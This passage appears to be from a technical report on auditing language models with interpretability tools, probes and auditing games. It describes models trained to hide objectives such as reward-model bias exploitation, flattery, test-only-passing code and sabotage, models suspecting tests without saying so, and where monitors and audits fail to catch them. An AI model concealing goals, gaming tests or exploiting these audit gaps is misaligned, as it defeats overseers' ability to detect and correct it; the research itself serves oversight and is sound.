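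Donnelly and colleagues' model would allow a direct test if there were a dictionary for its activations. Researchers could run the model on several thousand prompts, record which answers contain the section sign, and compare the two probes using activations from before the answer. They should train both probes to predict the sign itself, hold out whole benchmarks for testing, and report results on real conversations separately. The sign appears in about 15 percent of answers to real conversations, so 2,000 such conversations would provide roughly 300 positive examples. Harmful requests would be harder to cover. The sign rarely appears in answers to them unless the system prompt announces an evaluation, and a probe could then succeed just by detecting the announcement.

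## What the auditor reads: labels, neurons and text

A person reviewing a flagged request reads feature names such as "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia", perhaps with a bar showing how active each feature is, and judges the request from those rather than from the code itself. This further reduction can lose information that the code kept.

### From code to judgement

Let T be what the reviewer takes from the labels. Researchers write the labels in advance, so T depends on the activation only through the code Z. For an ideal predictor, the losses add up as they did for short lists of features:

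I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(Z;Y|T)

A sufficient code makes the first term on the right zero but has no effect on the second.

Suppose a feature is 0 on the 90 percent of requests that are harmless, 4 on the 2 percent that openly ask how to build a weapon, and 1 on the 8 percent that ask for the parts without saying what they are for. The last two groups are both harmful, so the feature predicts harm perfectly. But labels are based mostly on the texts with the highest values, so this feature's label is likely to be something like "Open requests to build a weapon". A reviewer who trusts that label will dismiss a value of 1 as noise and miss four in five harmful requests. The feature's value carries 0.47 bits of information about harm, while the reviewer's judgement carries only 0.07, even though the label accurately describes the texts it was based on.

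Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives real examples from neurons, the model's own units, which researchers label in much the same way. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and the steam engines of the period. When its activations seemed unrelated to these topics, the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

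Labels can leave out a unit's effect altogether. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's computation for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

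A reviewer can learn nothing from "feature 11,204 = 3.7" alone, so even an imperfect label greatly increases the information they can use.

### How far to trust readability scores

Readability scores come from the automatic check described earlier, in which a language model uses a feature's label to predict where the feature activates in new text. The scores depend heavily on which text is used. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing no activations. On such a sample, the label "Socrates" could get a perfect score by predicting no activations, and so could a label for almost anything else that is rare.

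A high score also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary dictionaries with three kinds that were partly random. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder's directions were random, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder. In the main comparison, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when probes could use only a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

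"Random" is a slightly misleading name for the second kind. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component 0.6 times its length along something learned. This leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A label can also correctly describe when a partly random feature activates, which is what a reviewer needs to interpret it. But the comparison does undermine the inference that if the labels are good, the features are the concepts the model uses.

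The same paper's test on artificial data is more worrying for auditors. Korznikov and colleagues built activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. A dictionary could therefore have accurate labels but none for the rare kind of request an auditor is looking for.

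Small differences between scores may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a set of standard benchmarks five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary. Readability scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.03, between ordinary and partly random dictionaries, so the ordinary ones are probably slightly more readable. But when Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points, the differences between the variants' readability scores were indistinguishable from chance variation in training.

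Chanin also checked benchmarks against artificial data with known features. Two benchmarks, which delete features and measure the effect on probes, failed several checks, and at some settings their scores got worse during training. Readability scores could not be checked this way because artificial features have no meaning to put into words. The most reliable benchmark was a version of the 113-task comparison described earlier, with probes limited to a few features. For an auditor choosing a dictionary, probe performance on the audit's own target is therefore better evidence than a readability score.

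Average scores can also mislead, because most evaluations give each feature equal weight, but a few features account for much of what a reviewer sees. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's dominance, which is its share of the total feature activation on an input. In the typical dictionary, the ten features that activate most often made up 7.8 percent of this total, and in some dictionaries they made up more than 30 percent. If those ten were unreadable in a dictionary of 16,000 and every other label was perfect, the average score would be 99.9 percent, yet the reviewer could not interpret 7.8 percent of the activation on a typical input. Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern across hundreds of dictionaries, in which the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates.

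Weighting labels by dominance is an improvement, but a feature can dominate the code and be unrelated to harm. For a given audit, it makes more sense to weight each label by how much its feature contributes to the probe's score. The auditor can also directly measure how much information is lost when reviewers read the labels instead of the code. Reviewers estimate the probability of harm from the labels alone, and the auditor then tests whether adding the code to their estimates improves the predictions. This repeats the nested comparison, with the reviewers' estimates in place of the code and the code in place of the activation.

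### Neurons as a complete description

A dictionary is a second model that someone has to train, and its errors come with it. The language model already has units of its own. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The neurons are the units inside the MLP. If neuron i has activation h_i, the MLP's output is

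m = Σ_i h_i v_i

where v_i is a fixed vector for that neuron (some models also add a constant). The neuron activations therefore determine the output exactly. There is no reconstruction error, and m can tell an auditor nothing about any target that the neurons don't.

This holds only for what the MLP adds. The activation X in the residual stream also includes the token's starting vector and the outputs of attention blocks and earlier MLPs. If attention has copied a sign of harmful intent from an earlier token, the neurons of one layer might not reflect it.

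Reading every neuron is also impractical. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This model routes each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. At each layer, the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. Those 320 neurons cover only one layer, yet they are four times as many as the 80 features in a typical sparse code. Dropping the other neurons also brings back an error term, which carries the same risks as a dictionary's error term.

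### Are neurons readable?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 judged about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. With newer tools, Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The figures are preliminary, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what counts as one job.

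Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, the neurons can be readable even when the individual numbers in X are not.

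A specific behaviour may also depend on few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They replaced most neurons with their average values and found that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly. About as many dictionary features were needed to do the same. However, grammatical agreement is much simpler than harmful intent, and the test concerned the model's next word, not a judgement about the request.

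Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons written by AI agents. A judge that saw only the description could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Activations simulated from the description also undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. But random text is an easy comparison. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of passage and a neuron activates on one passage in 1,000, only about 2 percent of the passages the judge picks out would activate the neuron.

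The broader case also faces objections. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of dropping weak neurons on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons per token still rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, so an auditor has more to read per token as models grow. The 7.8 percent that sufficed in the Qwen model is evidently not typical.

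An older objection comes from vision. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the most important principal components gave more complete and interpretable explanations than the most important neurons. This may not carry over to current language models. Cammarata found that changing the architecture of another early image model, without changing its size or training data, raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99 percent.

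The most useful evidence for an auditor is how well neurons detect a given concept. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a concept, using each neuron's description, its most activating passages and a readout of its output vector. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who has labels should therefore still train a probe. Neurons are more attractive when there are no labels, since this method doesn't need them or a trained dictionary.

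### Turning activations into text

Dictionaries and neurons both give the reviewer a list of units to piece together. A natural language autoencoder replaces the list with a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models, a describer that turns an activation into text and a rebuilder that turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. The describer receives the activation in place of one token's vector in its prompt. The rebuilder, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, sees nothing but the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair as follows:

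1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at random points and describes what a language model might be "thinking" there. The describer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the rebuilder learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.
2. The describer then writes its own text T for new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards it with −‖X − X̂_T‖², where X̂_T is the rebuilder's output, so texts that allow a closer reconstruction become more likely.
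3. At the same time, the rebuilder learns to predict the original activations from the describer's texts.

The reconstructions account for 30 to 40 percent of the variance in X after the first step and 60 to 80 percent after full training. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so the text doesn't have to convey an activation's length.

The reward does not require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could develop a private code in which, for instance, paragraph order carried information. The text might then be sufficient for the rebuilder but useless to a person, which is another form of the gap between code and label. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each text, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the rebuilder evidently relies mostly on the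 ordinary meaning. Cutting the text to two or three sentences made the reconstructions much worse, which suggests that a reviewer who reads only a summary misses a good deal of the information.

### Unspoken suspicion of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had a grader check each description for signs that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if even one description showed such signs. More than 5 percent of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

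The paper reports that in ordinary use the method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts (4 percent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 14 percent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

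These rates are useful for comparing settings, but they don't measure how often the model suspects a test. Reading more tokens would raise the rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5 percent of transcripts would have at least one false flag among their 50 descriptions.

The researchers also tested whether the measure changes when the model's suspicion should change. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the describer's input was the same activations the researchers had just edited along that direction. A better check was rewriting the prompts to look more realistic, which lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. But the rewriting also changed the format, so the rate might partly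 reflect how much a prompt looks like a benchmark question.

The descriptions can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model's output mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions indicated awareness of a test. The descriptions omitted the suspicion even at tokens right next to such a mention. Either the activations at those tokens and the layer used did not contain the suspicion, or the descriptions left it out.

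### Invented details

The describer's text also contains false statements. Its description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Removing true statements also worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training.

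These checks all concern statements about the prompt, which anyone can compare with the original text. A reviewer can't check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" this way. The describer is a capable language model, so it could also infer from the activation something plausible that the original model never concluded.

A sufficient text can still be false. A describer that always wrote "harmless" for harmful requests and "harmful" for harmless ones would produce a sufficient text, because anyone who knew the rule could recover the right answer. But a reviewer who believed the text would be wrong every time. An audit based on text therefore needs to check how accurate readers' judgements are, as well as how much information the text keeps.

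The method also requires a lot of compute. The describer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Probes and dictionaries need far less compute to run on all of a model's traffic.

### Completeness and readability

| What the auditor reads | What it leaves out | What makes it hard to read |
|---|---|---|
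| Dictionary labels | The reconstruction error, and whatever the labels omit | Dozens of names per token, with the most dominant features the least clear |
| Neurons | Nothing of the MLP's output if the auditor keeps them all, but possibly information that came through attention | Hundreds or more per layer and token |
| Generated text | 20 to 40 percent of the variance | Invented details, and writing that gets worse during training |

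An auditor can't rank labels, neurons and text from the figures behind the table, because a share of variance and a rise in loss measure different things and neither refers to a target Y. But an auditor with a fixed linear probe can compare all three on the probe's score. With a dictionary, the unexplained part of the score is w·e, as before. For a probe on the MLP's output, the score splits exactly into one term per neuron, h_i(w·v_i), so the auditor knows how much the unread neurons contribute. With text, the unexplained part is w·(X − X̂_T), and the auditor can delete a sentence, rebuild the activation and see how much the score changes.

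The last of these checks depends on the rebuilder, which may use a detail that a person would overlook. So the auditor also needs to show reviewers each kind of reading for requests already known to be harmful or harmless, and count how many harmful requests they miss.

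## Audits without a fixed question

All the measurements so far need a target Y, such as whether a request is harmful. Before a release, an auditor may have no such target and just want to know whether anything is wrong with the model.

### Sufficiency needs a target

The condition Y ⊥ X | Z is true or false only once Y is specified. In the coin example, the code that keeps A and drops B is sufficient for A, but it loses half a bit of information about "A and B" and all information about B. Nobody can say whether it is sufficient for "finding problems" without a list of the problems.

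An auditor with a list of targets can ask whether a code is sufficient for that list. If the activation determines every target on the list, the code is sufficient for the whole list exactly when it is sufficient for each target separately. A longer list requires the code to keep more information. If each of 100 targets depends on its own direction in X, the auditor needs 100 directions. For any one activation, a code with 80 active features captures at most 80 directions, so it will lose information about some targets unless those targets are closely correlated with what it keeps.

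### Sufficiency for every target in a class

An auditor who can't list the targets might ask for a code that is sufficient for every target in some class, and hope that the class includes the unknown behaviour. Suppose the class contains every yes/no question about the activation. If two different activations have the same code, some question in the class has a different answer for each, and it can't be answered from the code. The code must therefore give every activation a different value, which means keeping all the information in X.

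Exact codes nearly always do this already, as argued earlier, but in a form that no realistic probe could use. So suppose the auditor allows only linear predictors and limits the class to weighted sums w·X. The class still includes each of the 2,048 numbers in X. If linear probes on Z can predict all of them exactly, those probes together form a decoder with no reconstruction error, so the code must again keep all of X.

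The auditor could accept a small average loss over the class instead. If w is a random direction of length 1 and the auditor estimates w·X from the reconstruction, the error is w·e, and

average of (w·e)² = ‖e‖² / d

where d is the number of dimensions. Training an autoencoder to make e small therefore also reduces the loss on a random linear target. But a small average can hide a very bad case. Suppose X varies equally and independently in 2,048 directions, and the code keeps all but one of them perfectly. Only 0.05 percent of the variance is unexplained, yet the code contains nothing about a target that depends on the missing direction. An auditor has no reason to expect a hidden objective to behave like a random direction.

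### Discovering concepts

Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and discovery doesn't require the features to be sufficient.

One of their main examples of discovery is a study of why some news headlines get more engagement than others. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of text, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model turn each one into a hypothesis about headlines. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

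A code that is far from sufficient can still lead an auditor to the right hypothesis. An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of audit because, once a person has named the concept, they can label texts for it directly and ignore the feature. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain an unwanted behaviour, and a feature is active on 30 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the rest. If the feature were used as a monitor, it would miss 700 cases. But 300 of the 399 transcripts on which it is active contain the behaviour, so an auditor who reads ten of them will typically see the behaviour in seven or eight. The auditor can then label more transcripts and fit a probe to X, which may catch many of the cases the feature missed.

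The researchers in the headline study had measured engagement, so they had a target and needed only to find the concepts that predict it. An auditor looking for behaviour that no one has named yet has no such score for ranking features. A rough substitute is the difference between suspicious and ordinary transcripts, or between a model and its predecessor.

It is also unclear whether dictionaries are better at discovery than simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that baselines without SAEs did about as well at identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) that SAEs were useful for discovery. In the online debate about that team's earlier results, a commenter replying to Marks compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses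 than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor an expensive dictionary.

### A game with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams. They had trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Part of the training used invented documents describing 52 of these biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

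Semantic search, which finds passages in the training data that are close in meaning to a query, was a strong alternative to dictionaries. Marks took its success mainly as a sign that interpretability is needed less often than expected, because people can learn more from training data without it. However, semantic search requires access to the training data, which in this case included invented documents that described the biases outright. There might be no such documents for a flaw that emerged by accident.

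*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) reports that an AI agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability found the objective in 13 percent of attempts at the same game. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well the agent would do on other models.

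In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. In the original game, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's messages, and 11.4 percent did when it completed a third-person description of the assistant. Both rates were near zero in the replication.

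The researchers then tried a dictionary that Goodfire had trained on the unmodified Llama model. They examined the 20 features most active on the token that marks the start of the model's turn. One was also active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or encouraging people to vote. In the unmodified model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. An auditor who relied on a label based on that text would probably have ignored the feature. The researchers already knew the objective and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

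### AuditBench

One planted objective is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models by giving Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes only the listed tests. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

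The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The table gives success rates across all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
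| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer begun by someone else, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. In each, a second model writes varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the attempts where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

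The leading tool probably also benefited from how the researchers trained the models. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, and these models may reproduce those documents when they continue raw text. On the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

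SAEs provided little benefit for any group of models. The best tools that use activations were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and steering with directions derived from confessions. SAEs helped most clearly with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one comparison in 130, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from many. The improvement is still plausible, because the features concerned AI governance and regulation. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompt-based tools.

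Two failures had different causes. For the model that wrote code to pass only the listed tests, the dictionary showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions instead of forming a hypothesis from that feature. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no tool that used activations helped expose it. The SAE tool ran on 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. Even a fully sufficient set of features can't help an auditor whose prompts don't produce the relevant activations.

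The agent faced no penalty for wrong guesses, so these success rates measure how well it generates hypotheses, not how well it confirms them. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find.

Audits do better against a model that isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of the two benign models. With only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 37 percent, because an auditor with that rate would catch all three about 5 percent of the time.

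### Reference feature atlases

A dictionary for a single model doesn't show which of its features are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare each model with four others. They run the four reference models on the same text and train an autoencoder that turns their activations into one shared code, z. For a fifth model with activation X, they fit a linear decoder D to predict X from z. This gives

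X = Dz + r

where r is the part that the decoder can't reproduce. They then train a second dictionary on r, so the search concentrates on the reconstruction error.

To test the method, Wu and Che planted three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen with about 7 billion parameters. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy and advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the second dictionary's features by how much more active each was on answers that pursued the objective than on control answers. The planted objective's feature ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on two models. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions in r cut the rate at which the models pursued their objectives from 100 percent to zero.

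This is good evidence that the method can locate a known behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can discover an unknown one. The ranking compared answers that pursued the objective with answers that didn't, so the researchers already knew what to look for. An auditor willing to read a dozen features would also have found the objective with either of the other dictionaries.

A feature of r isn't necessarily unique to the fifth model either. The shared code left 59 percent of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73 percent for Qwen, but also 31 to 53 percent for the reference models. Much of r may therefore be ordinary content that the code represents badly. The method also treats a flaw as normal if all the reference models share it, as Wu and Che acknowledge.

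### A two-stage audit

An auditor can combine the strengths of dictionaries and raw activations by using them in turn:

1. **Discovery:** Run the model on varied prompts and compare its feature values on suspicious and ordinary transcripts. Read the passages where the most different features are active, and write down hypotheses about the model's behaviour.
2. **Confirmation:** Turn each hypothesis into a target Y with a written criterion. Label new transcripts, fit a probe to the raw activations, and test it on transcripts that played no part in the search or the fitting.

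Sufficiency becomes well defined once the auditor specifies Y. If the auditor then wants to monitor the behaviour through features, a nested comparison can show how much information about Y the code loses.

The second stage can eliminate false leads. If 10,000 irrelevant features each have a 1 percent chance of looking different between the two sets of transcripts, about 100 of them will. If the auditor tests ten of these on new transcripts, each at the 0.5 percent level, the chance that at least one of them survives is at most 5 percent.

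Confirmation can also make up for a feature that responds to only some cases, provided the labelled examples include cases the feature missed. In the earlier example, a probe trained only on the 300 cases the feature found might also miss the other 700. The auditor should therefore label a random sample as well. A sample of 2,000 transcripts would contain about 20 cases of the behaviour, and on average the feature would have missed 14 of them.

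Confirming a behaviour is difficult when no labelled data separate it from an innocent imitation. Marks expects interpretability to help most in this situation. A person may still be able to remove the features for an unwanted concept without labelled examples of it. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that relied on gender to predict people's occupations from their biographies. But deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. A reply to Marks questioned whether auditors would be unable to create the missing data if they put in enough effort.

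The second stage can't correct an omission in the first. If no feature responds to the behaviour, or no prompt brings it out, nobody forms a hypothesis to test. This is a serious risk for rare behaviours, because dictionaries can miss most of the rarer directions, as Korznikov and colleagues found. The raw activations may contain the missing information, but the auditor can't fit a probe for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

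Using several search methods reduces this risk. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent failed in 1 of 16 attempts with the best text-continuation tool and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. If those failures were independent, using both would cut the failure rate from about 6 percent with the text-continuation tool alone to about 3 percent.

An unsuccessful search is limited evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. The best overall success rate in AuditBench is 58 percent. If the auditor's search has that chance of finding such a behaviour, finding nothing lowers the 10 percent to 4.5 percent. If the search has only a 22 percent chance, the average for the hardest group of models, finding nothing lowers it only to 8 percent.
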